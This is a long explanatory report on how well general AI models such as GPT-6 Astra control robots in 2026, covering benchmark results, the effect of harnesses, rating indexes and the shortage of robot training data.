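General models still mostly failed to control robots directly in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). One part of the study used a simulated arm and kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove. The model moved the gripper by giving seven numbers at a time, and received pictures and force readings after every movement. The researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move, so none failed just for being slow. Claude Mythos Preview did best, completing 5.5% of its attempts, and many of the other models completed none. MolmoAct, a VLA trained for this kind of work, scored 86% on LIBERO, according to Understanding Robots.

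The models often completed part of a task without finishing it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object considerably more often than Opus 4 and 4.1. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks, because it made fewer mistakes that needed correcting.

Results depended at least as much on the interface as on the model. This was clearest with a four-legged robot. When Opus 4.6 set the forces in the robot's joints at every time step, it could keep the robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. Several models did better by writing a Python program to control the joints, and the best of these programs balanced the robot for nearly two seconds, close to the length of the test. When a pretrained walking policy controlled the legs and the model chose only speed and direction, the models could navigate simple surroundings. Mythos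 Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of eleven navigation tests, which included mazes and a search for a hidden ball. It is hard to judge from these results how good any model is at robotics, because the same model with the same robot ranged from almost incapable to fairly competent, depending on the interface.

A humanoid was even harder to control. No model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position, although newer models were somewhat better at keeping it upright.

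General models scored far higher on manipulation when they supervised a VLA than when they controlled the robot directly. However, even the best supervisors did slightly worse overall than the VLA did alone, because they sometimes overruled movements that would have worked. Earlier models cancelled out most of the VLA's ability in this way. In July, the strongest models provided a net benefit mainly on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

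### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

Within days of Astra's release on 3 September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, 50 times each, using the interface described above. It succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.48%. DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained robot policies then on the benchmark's public leaderboard, had scored 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.88% with the same interface and number of attempts.

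RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five groups and gives each group equal weight in the average. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 | 0.00 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 | 0.00 |
| Long sequences | 8.25 | 19.50 | 0.00 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 | 1.67 |
| Open-ended | 31.00 | 2.08 | 2.75 |
| Average | 22.48 | 19.34 | 0.88 |

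Astra came first overall, although DM0.5 beat it in three of the five groups. Its lead comes from tasks in which the robot has to understand something unusual. It succeeded 40% of the time at solving an equation with objects on the table and 60% of the time at arranging digits into the largest number, while no trained policy reached 5% on either task. But it built a tower only 2% of the time (against 78.7% for the best policy) and never inserted tubes into a rack (against 59.3%).

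A mahjong task shows both halves of this pattern. The robot has to complete a set of tiles by matching the one its opponent has just played. Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt in which Astra picked out the right tile, which requires knowing the game. But Astra failed all 50 of its attempts, while the best trained policy succeeded in 90% of its attempts.

Astra's narrow lead over DM0.5 is weak evidence because the two were tested under different conditions. Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies never had. Trained policies usually learn from a benchmark's own demonstrations, and Astra had none in these runs. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.5 is much better evidence, because only the model changed and success rose about 25-fold. Understanding Robots reports that the evaluation company Robocurve saw a similar jump on a real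 robot, where placing a block in a bowl succeeded 5% of the time with Anthropic's Fable 5 and 95% with Astra.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the acceleration claim. Astra was not marketed as a robot policy, yet replacing another general model with it turned a controller that could do almost nothing into one that beat every trained policy on the leaderboard. Other frontier models may not have improved as much. DeepSeek-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached only 1.92% in a smaller test with the same interface.

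### How much the harness contributes

Researchers call the software between a general model and a robot a harness. It determines which pictures the model gets, which commands the model can give, and when the arm stops. Several groups suspected that the harness was partly responsible for Astra's weakness at precise work.

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) started with the same harness and changed one thing at a time. They tested on 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks and measured results with RoboDojo's score out of 100, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. The original harness scored 29.7.

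At first, the model had pictures from only the last two turns. Keeping the whole history of the attempt, in a continuing session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, let the model use earlier pictures of objects that the arm had since hidden, and raised the score to 34.7. The path planner also sometimes produced a wild motion that swept the arm across the table, and the model got no new picture until the motion was over. Cutting every motion off after 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, gave the model a new picture sooner and raised the score to 38.0.

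The score for precision tasks at this stage was 25.0, compared with 12.7 for the original harness and 24.8 for DM0.5. The match with DM0.5 is rough because there were so few attempts, and the precision score varied a good deal as Wang and colleagues tried other changes.

Information about depth helped most. When the researchers added images that showed the distance to each point, Astra closed the gripper on nothing 16 times in videos of 42 attempts, down from 41 times. Even depth estimates that another AI model made from ordinary pictures helped, although they were off by tens of centimetres. Finally, the researchers let Astra run code to calculate an object's position from its place in the picture, and removed the limit on the number of turns. The score reached 50.3, with full success in 43.3% of attempts. Most of the remaining failures were specific to individual tasks, such as a slipping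 grasp or an accidental knock.

The Auriga Technical Report takes this approach further with a harness that measures objects in three dimensions, shows the model a preview of each motion before the arm moves, and stops the arm if it goes outside limits the model has set. With this harness, Astra succeeded in 57.7% of 6,300 attempts at the RoboDojo tasks.

StellarEdge's team also ran an experiment to separate Astra's decisions from the arm's movements. They gave the model a command, impossible on a real robot, that moved an object along a chosen path without the arm touching it. The object still stopped when it hit something and fell when released. Astra succeeded in 76.2% of 210 attempts with this command, compared with 22.5% on the same attempts with the arm and the original harness. The team concluded that the model is much better at deciding what to do than at carrying it out.

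That is probably right, but the comparison overstates the gap. The version without the arm apparently also had Auriga's measuring tools, and its model was set to reason for longer. Auriga's own result on those 210 attempts, 59.2%, is a fairer baseline. Measured against it, removing the arm adds 17 percentage points instead of 54, so a good part of the apparent clumsiness was a lack of information about where things were.

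The gains on RoboDojo came from robotics work as well as a better model. The success rate rose by about 22 points when Astra replaced GPT-5.5, and by another 35 when engineers replaced the harness. The second gain came from calibrating cameras, checking for collisions and measuring slip. StellarEdge's engineers revised the harness over 13 rounds by studying its failures on RoboDojo itself, so the 57.7% success rate partly reflects familiarity with the benchmark. But they then ran the finished harness on RoboCasa365, a benchmark with a mobile robot in unfamiliar simulated kitchens. It succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the best agent that had help from a VLA.

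Success depends on the model as well as the harness. Pikus, Saunders and colleagues at Luma AI (2026) tested this on real robot arms in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*. In their harness, Astra succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at ten tabletop tasks, while Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model, succeeded in 5 of 30. In a harness made by Robocurve, Astra succeeded in only 11 of 30.

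### Demonstrations and ten times the steps

The Joint Research Team reports a far higher success rate on RoboDojo, 81.9%. It changed the conditions of the test in two ways.

First, Astra could study demonstrations before the test. For each task, it went through the benchmark's training recordings and wrote a package of notes, example movements, pictures and reusable code. The researchers then froze the package, and Astra started every attempt afresh with only that package. They regard this as fair because trained policies usually learn from the same recordings. Second, they allowed up to ten times the official number of steps. An attempt that reached the usual limit continued from wherever the objects had ended up.

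Nearly all the improvement on RoboDojo came from the extra steps. The Joint Research Team says that raising the step limit roughly tripled Astra's success rate, which implies a rate of about 27% at the normal limit with demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues measured 22.48% without demonstrations, but the harnesses differ, so the demonstrations may not explain any of the five-point gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration per task, its success rate fell, and Wang and colleagues also found no clear benefit from demonstrations.

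Demonstrations helped more on four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, where they raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%. The benefit shrinks as tasks become less like the recorded demonstrations. This limits how much demonstrations can help a generalist robot, whose work consists largely of tasks nobody has recorded.

Extra steps help because Astra can often detect a failed grasp and try again. The precision tasks improved the most, as expected if Astra was missing by small distances and eventually succeeding. A trained policy might also improve with ten times the steps, but the other models' published scores use the normal limit, so comparing Astra's 81.9% with DM0.5's 19.34% doesn't show which is better. The table shows how widely Astra's results vary on this benchmark.

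| Study | What Astra had to work with | Success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Original harness | 22.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-GEAR, a small set of general tools | 26.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Full history, short motions, estimated depth, code for coordinates | 43.3% (111 attempts) |
| *Auriga Technical Report* | 3D measurements, previews and checks on each motion | 57.7% |
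| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |

The Joint Research Team tested Astra on real robots with eight combinations of arms, hands and bodies. It found that Astra could no longer rely on repeated attempts to succeed, because of safety, wear on the machinery and the need to finish in reasonable time. Some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, also cannot be reversed. Even in simulation, Astra could not reliably recover from serious mistakes, and it often had trouble identifying which part of a task was unfinished.

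### Nvidia's test and trials on real robots

The figure that the press quoted most when OpenAI dissolved its robotics team came from Astranomy, a study by the chip maker Nvidia. *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 tasks, with no training on robot data. It succeeded 74.8% of the time in a continuing Codex session and 66.3% of the time in a simpler arrangement that Nvidia called Direct Policy.

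Reporters compared this result with 51%, the best score for a specialised robot model on the benchmark's leaderboard. Nvidia did not run that model in its study, so the comparison mixes two sources, though there is little doubt that the language-model agent did better. The specialised models Nvidia did run scored 36.8% and 28.0% (π0.5). AMP1, a later entry on the leaderboard, which Nvidia maintains, also uses a language model as an agent and scored 86.0%.

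Astra did about three times as well on RoboLab as it had in its first test on RoboDojo. The harness may explain part of the difference, but the tasks probably matter too. RoboLab tests whether a robot can pick objects by colour or size, count them, turn or stack them, and follow instructions about their relative positions. Much of this requires understanding, which general models were already good at. Pikus and colleagues adapted the benchmark to a two-armed robot and got 72.2% from Astra and 61.2% from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so by autumn more than one company's model had this ability.

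Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark for the opposite kind of task, called LIBERO-GeoMotion. Its instructions are easy to understand, but the movements have to satisfy strict geometric conditions, such as turning an object while moving it and ending at a precise angle. Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time without demonstrations.

They also tried Astra on real robots, where it succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstrations. It reliably picked up objects and put them elsewhere, but it failed some of the more constrained tasks every time. Several failures involved unsafe grasps or movements the arm could not make. Zhang and colleagues had seen similar problems in their own hardware trials, some of which damaged equipment.

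Astra's success rate on real arms was 40% in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 29 out of 30 in Pikus and colleagues' tests the same autumn. Pikus and colleagues chose tabletop tasks from the RoboLab list, and their harness used depth cameras and a separate vision model to give Astra the measured position of every object. Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept their tools minimal and included tasks that were likely to expose weaknesses. Neither result measures how often Astra would succeed at a job picked at random from a house or a warehouse, and no study has tried to sample jobs that way.

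Results on other kinds of robot show the same division of labour. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), from a Chinese robotics company, reports that Astra followed spoken-style route instructions through simulated buildings 92% of the time and found named objects 82% of the time, though with long detours. It struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robotic hand around an object. On a humanoid, it beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 tasks, but pretrained controllers moved the body. For gripper tasks, the team had Astra set up the contact and π0.5 complete the task, and this combination succeeded 48% of the time on part of RoboDojo.

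All this weakens Moravec's paradox but does not refute it. A model that learned mostly from text, pictures and code can now move a robot arm to a target it selects, detect a miss and correct it. Few roboticists expected this in 2025. The model still does badly at tasks that require exact contact, fast reactions or the coordination of many fingers.

### Isola's case for cloud-run models

MIT professor Phillip Isola drew a broader conclusion four days after Astra's release. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares a robot to other tools a language model can operate, such as a calculator, a search engine or a computer. His claim is more about how fast robotic ability could spread than about how good it is.

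Isola argues that most robots now run their own software on board, with a model fitted to each type of machine, so companies must repeat the engineering work for every new design. A general model runs in a data centre, is not tuned to any one robot, and already has enormous infrastructure behind it. A robot's owner would only have to give the model access to the sensors and motors over the internet. The robot would need no new parts, and its abilities would improve whenever the model did. A car might be as easy to control as a factory arm. Isola accepts that specialised systems still perform far better on their own tasks. But if he is right, millions of existing machines could gain mediocre general abilities almost at once, whereas the older approach would give excellent general abilities to only a few.

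He concedes that models respond slowly, that internet connections add delay, and that controlling robots this way may be less reliable than using proven systems, which matters most where people could get hurt. He suspects these limits can be overcome. He also notes that the internet connection would give hackers a way in.

Other researchers think the first of these limits is more serious. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra is too slow and reacts too little to sudden changes. He added that it is far too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small local model in case the connection failed. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon made much the same point to Fortune, according to Infobae. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, was impressed by the new model's abilities but said, "Currently it's not very useful." None of them denies that a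 cloud model could do the planning while something smaller keeps the robot steady. Anthropic's four-legged robot worked this way, and Berman and colleagues note that most commercial four-legged robots already have a suitable walking policy available. The Joint Research Team divided the work in the same way on a humanoid.

Astra went from 11 successes in 30 to 29 in 30 on the same tasks when engineers changed its harness, the software around the model, so exposing a robot's controls may not be enough, as Isola suggests it is. Someone has to write that software, calibrate the cameras and set limits for each new robot. This is much less work than training a policy, and some of it carries over from one robot to the next. In the harness that Pikus and colleagues built, the only model-facing part that has to change is the written description of the robot and its cameras. Estimated depth also helped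 Astra when it had only ordinary pictures, so existing robots may not need depth cameras. Still, many factory robots have poor cameras and unpublished control software, and they would not become capable immediately.

Pikus and colleagues also question whether the model needs to be so large. When they examined why Qwen 3.6 27B failed in their harness, they found that its plan named the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. They then trained it on 40 simple tasks entirely in simulation, rewarding it when it succeeded, without a larger teacher model or recordings of real robots. Afterwards, 85% of its movement commands were correct, and it matched Astra's score of 29 out of 30 on the real arms. It also did a few things it hadn't been trained to do, such as passing a test tube from one hand to the other in mid-air.

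After that training, using the small model no longer counts as direct control in the strict sense, and ten tabletop tasks are limited evidence that it matches Astra. But the result suggests that robots could get much of the same ability from an open model that a robot company trains and runs itself, without a frontier model. Isola's prediction about speed could still hold, since a company can also copy a small model to many robots. In simulation, the trained model worked on a type of arm it had not been trained on, succeeding 55.9% of the time on RoboLab-120. It was still too big to run on board most robots, and in these tests it ran on a data-centre chip.

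## How closely robot control tracks general AI ability

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo, but that result compares only two models from one company. Testing whether robot control usually improves along with general ability requires results from many models on a common scale. Playground, which ranks robot policies and offers to test developers' models, has built such a scale, called the Robot Intelligence Index.

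### The Robot Intelligence Index

The ratings come from several robot benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five of them back to January 2025 and also uses results from RoboDojo-RC, which runs on real robots. The ratings cover both trained policies and general models that control robots.

The scale works like chess ratings. If one system has a rating $D$ points above another, the odds that it outscores the other on a benchmark they have both taken are

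$$\text{odds} = 10^{D/400}$$

π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, has a rating of 2051. The difference is 801 points, and $10^{801/400}$ is about 100, so Astra would be expected to beat π0 about 100 times for every loss.

That does not make Astra 100 times as capable, although Playground describes changes in these odds as changes in "relative capabilities". A policy that finishes 4% of its tasks and always beats one that finishes 2% would have a far higher rating, even though both fail nearly all their tasks. LADDER, a benchmark from Nvidia and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests robot models on sequences of actions. According to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*, one of the leading dedicated robot models could move a single object but almost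 never managed five or more actions in a row. General models did better, but even the best completed only about a third of the sequences of eight to ten actions.

A single number for robot ability is also less reliable than one for a language model. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that the big AI developers all optimise for coding and agentic work, so their models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. Robot companies often tune a machine for particular tasks, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at another, so which model ranks first depends on the mix of tasks. Understanding Robots reckons that GPT-6 Astra could have lost first place on RoboDojo if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks of the kind it was bad at. Eight of the benchmark's 42 simulated tasks test instructions that were not in the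 training data, according to *RoboDojo* (2026), and this suits a general model very well. Pooling several benchmarks makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends on which benchmarks are chosen.

Ratings are also less reliable when some systems have far fewer comparisons than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that, in a test of several rating methods on language models, the commonly used Bradley-Terry method was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models. The same problem has come up in robotics. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) set up a shared evaluation on real robots, in which volunteers compare pairs of policies. Some teams left assigned comparisons unfinished, and the leaderboard now marks the policies with few results, according to *What Do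 Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* on the blog itcanthink. In Playground's index, GPT-6.2 Sol, a sister model of Astra, has a rating based on one robot benchmark.

The ratings are still not arbitrary. Nvidia found that policies rank in much the same order on its simulated RoboLab benchmark as on RoboArena's real robots, so simulated results are some guide to real ones.

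### Coding scores and robot ratings

General models often control robots by writing code, so models that are better at coding should be better at controlling robots. Playground tested this on 21 language models by comparing each one's robot rating with its average percentile on 13 independent coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81.

A rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and uses only their order. It is 1 when both lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The usual version, Spearman's, is

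$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's places on the two lists and $n$ is the number of models. If Playground used this version, a correlation of 0.81 among 21 models means that they were typically a little under four places out. The tenth-best programmer would usually come somewhere between sixth and fourteenth at robot control.

Robot control closely tracks general AI ability, but in the *VLM4VLA* experiments, general ability correlated with robot success on only one of three benchmarks. Improvements in general models seem to carry over to robots more reliably when the model itself controls the robot.

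However, the newest leaders are much better at robot control than their coding scores would suggest. Playground fitted a straight line to the 13 models released before October 2026 and measured how far above it later models were. It then did the same with a line that also accounted for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability.

| Model | Points above the line, coding only | Points above the line, coding and general ability |
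|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 362 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (one robot benchmark) | 237 | 198 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 186 |

By the formula above, a difference of 382 points multiplies the odds by nine. On individual coding benchmarks, the older models were typically within 90 to 160 points of the line. Other new models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were close to the line.

The shape of the scale probably doesn't explain the gap. A percentile cannot go above 100, while a robot rating has no upper limit, so a straight line might fit poorly for the very best programmers. But Gemini 4 Carbon is at the 84th percentile for coding and GPT-6.2 Astra is at the 86th, and only GPT-6.2 Astra is far from the line. The family that gained more in coding also gained less in robot control. From Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon, the coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating by 70 points.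 From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by 7 and the robot rating by 317 points.

Taking general ability into account barely changes the result, partly because the leading models score about the same on the measure used. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that the top models tie at 62 unless Fable 5.2 runs at its most expensive setting. There were signs of the same split in September. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the first Astra roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on general ability and Fable 5 on coding. Yet Astra did far better than Fable 5 in Robocurve's block-and-bowl test.

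### Why the newest models stand out

Playground believes that the AI laboratories have started to train their models specifically for robots, though it concedes that its public results cannot identify the cause. This guess is reasonable. OpenAI spent much of the past two years collecting robot data, and Anthropic published a RoboDojo success rate of 64.9% when it released Fable 5.2, as ChinaTalk reports, so both companies plainly care about robot performance. Such training can work. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a method called CaP-RL, in which a small language model writes robot programs in a physics simulator and gets a reward when they succeed. The model improved a great deal, as did the Qwen model that Luma AI trained on 40 simulated tasks.

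*Butter-Bench* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary. It tested language models as the planner for a household robot and found that models with extra training in reasoning about physical settings scored no higher. This result carries little weight here because the test is a year old and deliberately left out the control of movements, which is where Astra improved.

If robot training does explain the gap, the acceleration claim needs rewording. Robots would still benefit from general models, but the recent jump would have come from robotics work that happened to be done inside AI companies. The faster progress would last only as long as those companies kept funding that work, and nobody could predict it from progress in coding or mathematics.

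Spatial reasoning is the explanation most favourable to the claim. To place a gripper, a model must judge from flat images where objects are and how they will fit together, which few coding tests require. OpenAI advertised the first Astra with 3D designs the model had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* links that skill to its robot control. The launch charts for GPT-6.2 include a test of computer-aided design. Gemini did best on CaP-X, a benchmark for models that program robots, ahead of Claude and ChatGPT. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* suggests that Google's emphasis on images and the physical world may be the reason.

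A related ability may matter too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. A model that can do this should also learn more quickly how an unfamiliar gripper behaves. If skills of this kind explain the gap, then general progress is driving robotics, but the usual measures of general progress test the wrong skills, and a forecaster would do better to follow tests of spatial reasoning than tests of coding.

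Some of the gain could come from the software around the model, called the harness. In *Robotics Harness Optimization*, a coding agent that wrote its robot program in a single pass succeeded in 210 of 700 attempts. The same model and tools succeeded in 490 when run in a loop that repeatedly tested and revised the code. A developer that reports its own score can choose a good harness, so the score measures the model and the harness together. How this would affect the claim depends on the software. Better memory for long sessions, which AI companies build for programmers, is a by-product of general AI progress, while camera calibration is robotics work.

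The models may also have been trained on the tests, since RoboDojo's code and documentation are public. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* warns that a model trained in a benchmark's own simulated scenes can do well just by memorising them. If that happened here, part of the rise in ratings would not reflect progress.

A benchmark released eight days after GPT-6.2 Astra makes this unlikely to be the main reason. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes how Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model controlled the robot by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models got five practice runs per task before being tested with changed rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, up from 46.1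 for the first Astra, and Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, up from 29.1 for Fable 5.1. The two models that lead Playground's index also came first and second here, on tasks they could not have trained on.

That result is also evidence against the harness being the main cause, because all nine models used the same one. The remaining possible causes are robot training and spatial reasoning, and the public evidence cannot separate their effects. The two may not be fully distinct, because a laboratory that trains a model on thousands of simulated objects to make it better at engineering drawings also gives it practice for robotics.

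### The pace of general models and dedicated policies

According to Playground, the leading system's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months over two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since the start of September 2026. It attributes most of the jump to general models that work as coding agents. Dedicated robot policies are improving only at the slower rate. Doubling every five months would multiply the odds by about five in a year, while doubling every five weeks would multiply them by more than a thousand.

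The faster rate is much less certain than the slower one. From early September to early November the top score hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, MWA-Phoenix and SLA-Preview each held the lead in turn, all with odds of around 20 to 1 of beating π0. Then Fable 5.2 reached 50 to 1, and eight days later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 104 to 1. Those two releases added 281 points, about three quarters of the total gain since August. The figures look like a plateau followed by a jump, so although a curve fitted to them gives a doubling time, two releases are too few to establish a rate.

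The improvement was nevertheless broad. On the five benchmarks with the longest record, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, and then to 43% by late November. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in that year, but the leading policy's odds on them rose 21-fold in the following three months. That gain matters more than the overall rating because trained policies had clearly beaten the first Astra on precision tasks.

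Dedicated policies have also improved. The leader's odds rose only 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, so a policy that keeps to the two-year trend is improving faster than the whole field did that year. On Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard, π0 succeeded in no more than 6.4% of attempts in any group of tasks, while the best dedicated model now succeeds in about half.

The comparison is probably unfair to dedicated policies, because it leaves out many of the best ones. Understanding Robots points out that the leading American robotics companies, apart from Physical Intelligence with π0.5, rarely submit their models to independent tests. Generalist, Skild and Dyna have shown impressive videos, but outsiders can't rate a policy from a video. The slow trend may therefore describe the policies that companies and universities are willing to publish. By contrast, anyone can pay to test general models.

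The two groups are also not independent. Better backbones may contribute to the slower trend too. And if the laboratories have been training their models for robots, the comparison is partly between two approaches to robotics, one starting from a very large model and the other from a small one.

### What 21 related models can show

If the 21 models were independent, a correlation of 0.81 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.57 to 0.92. But a few companies made most of the models, and successive versions from one company share data, methods and staff, so the real uncertainty is wider.

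A bigger difficulty is that newer models are better at nearly everything, because their makers had more computing power, data and money. So robot ratings would presumably correlate with skill at translation too. Comparing models of the same age would help, but that leaves only a handful of models.

Some of the exceptions may be due to chance, because Playground picked the models furthest above the line after seeing the results, and there were only eight models from after September to choose from. Chance is still a poor explanation for a gap as large as Astra's, especially now that the same two models have come out on top in the humanoid test. But it could explain the gap for GPT-6.2 Sol, which has only one benchmark.

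The correlation also measures only whether the models rank in the same order. It could be just as high if every model on the list failed at nine tasks in ten, so it doesn't show how well a robot would perform if it were controlled by an AI that matched people at all knowledge work. Estimating that would require extending the trend beyond all existing models, and the newest models already deviate from that trend.

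Settling the cause would take an experiment, which a developer would probably have to agree to run. The developer would make four copies of one partly trained model and give each the same computing budget for further training. The first would get more ordinary training. The second would get spatial problems that don't involve robots, such as engineering drawings and questions about camera angles. The third would practise controlling simulated robots, and the fourth would do both the spatial problems and the robot practice. Researchers would then test every copy in two fixed harnesses, on public benchmark tasks and on equally hard unpublished tasks, including some with a robot arm that none of the copies had practised with.

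If the gains came from memorised benchmarks, the gains would shrink on the unpublished tasks. If the harness mattered most, changing it would affect the scores more than changing the copy. A large gain for the copy trained only on drawings and camera angles would be the best evidence yet that general ability carries over to robots. If only the copies with robot practice improved, Playground's guess would be right, and results on the unfamiliar arm would show how far that practice carried over to other machines.

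The main practical obstacle is the number of attempts needed. NVIDIA calculates that a policy with a 90% success rate over 70 attempts could easily have a true rate of 81% or 96%. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, the researchers would need about 400 attempts for each combination of copy, harness and task set, or 6,400 in all. StellarEdge ran about that many in simulation to test Auriga. On real robots, the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 attempts with six robots, according to Understanding Robots. At that rate, the whole experiment would take two months.

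Outsiders could do a cheaper version now with models already on sale. They could add a spatial test to Playground's comparison and run several generations from each company, using new tasks to rule out memorised benchmarks and a single harness to rule out differences in software. They could not tell whether a model's spatial skill came from robot training, because only the developers know what they trained it on.

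## Robot data and training that general AI does not supply

The web's text and pictures contain very little information about what a hand does. A photograph of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers are, but not how hard they squeeze, when the lid begins to loosen, or how the grip changes in the next tenth of a second. Written instructions leave out even more, because readers already know how to use their hands. *π0.7*, a Physical Intelligence paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues, points out that "open the fridge door" doesn't tell a robot how to take hold of the handle. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) makes the same point about Lego, noting that it is far easier to show someone how to press two bricks together than to explain it.

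To learn a movement directly, a policy needs recordings that pair what a robot sensed with the commands its motors received. Nobody produces motor commands as a by-product of daily life, so someone has to record them on purpose.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, put a number on the shortage in an editorial for Science Robotics. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at everything used to train a large VLM. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings reported by then came to about one year, and many people and robots working in parallel had needed nearly a year to make it. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot, the wait is the data required, $D$, divided by the rate of collection, $r$:

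$$T = \frac{D}{r} = \frac{100{,}000 \text{ years of data}}{1 \text{ year of data per year}} = 100{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and he wants to know how long that will take and how to shorten it. He doesn't mean his calculation as a forecast, but both of its inputs are open to question, and $r$ has already changed enormously.

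Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data from parcel-sorting machines in four years. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports more than 10,000 new hours a week. People film themselves at work for Figure's Index dataset, which grows by 35 minutes of material every second, according to Fox (2026) in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. If these rates stay constant, the time needed to collect a given amount of data differs greatly between them.

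| Source of data | Years of data collected per year | Years needed to reach 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, in Goldberg's example | 1 | 100,000 |
| Ambi's parcel sorters | 5.5 | 18,000 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 59 | 1,700 |
| Figure's Index, autumn 2026 | 2,100 | 48 |

The number for Index should be discounted the most. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes filters that remove poor, fraudulent and near-duplicate uploads, so less than 2,100 years of video reaches the model each year. Video of a person also contains no motor commands, so it isn't robot data by Goldberg's definition. The calculation depends most on whether such video can substitute for robot data. If it can, the collection rate has risen about two-thousandfold since Goldberg wrote. Figure says it is on a path to collecting a hundred times as much, which would cut the collection time from 48 years to about six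 months.

The figure of 100,000 years in $D$ is no more certain. Robot data is in short supply, but nobody knows the size of the shortage to within a factor of a thousand. An hour of reading covers perhaps 15,000 words, while an hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, most of them nearly alike, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. A robot that cleans kitchens could need less data than a chatbot because it does not have to know law, Python or Finnish, but it may need a great many examples of objects slipping. The estimate also assumes that robots learn nothing useful from other kinds of data, yet RT-2 recognised symbols that never appeared in its robot recordings.

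### Where robot data come from

Goldberg compares teleoperation to puppetry. An operator controls every motion of the robot, over and over, while the robot records the exact position of each joint. The data match the robot perfectly, but each hour of data takes an hour of both a skilled operator's time and a robot's. Generalist adds that operators usually cannot feel what the gripper is touching, often see it badly, and work with a delay. As a result, their demonstrations are slow and hesitant, and a policy that imitates them will be too.

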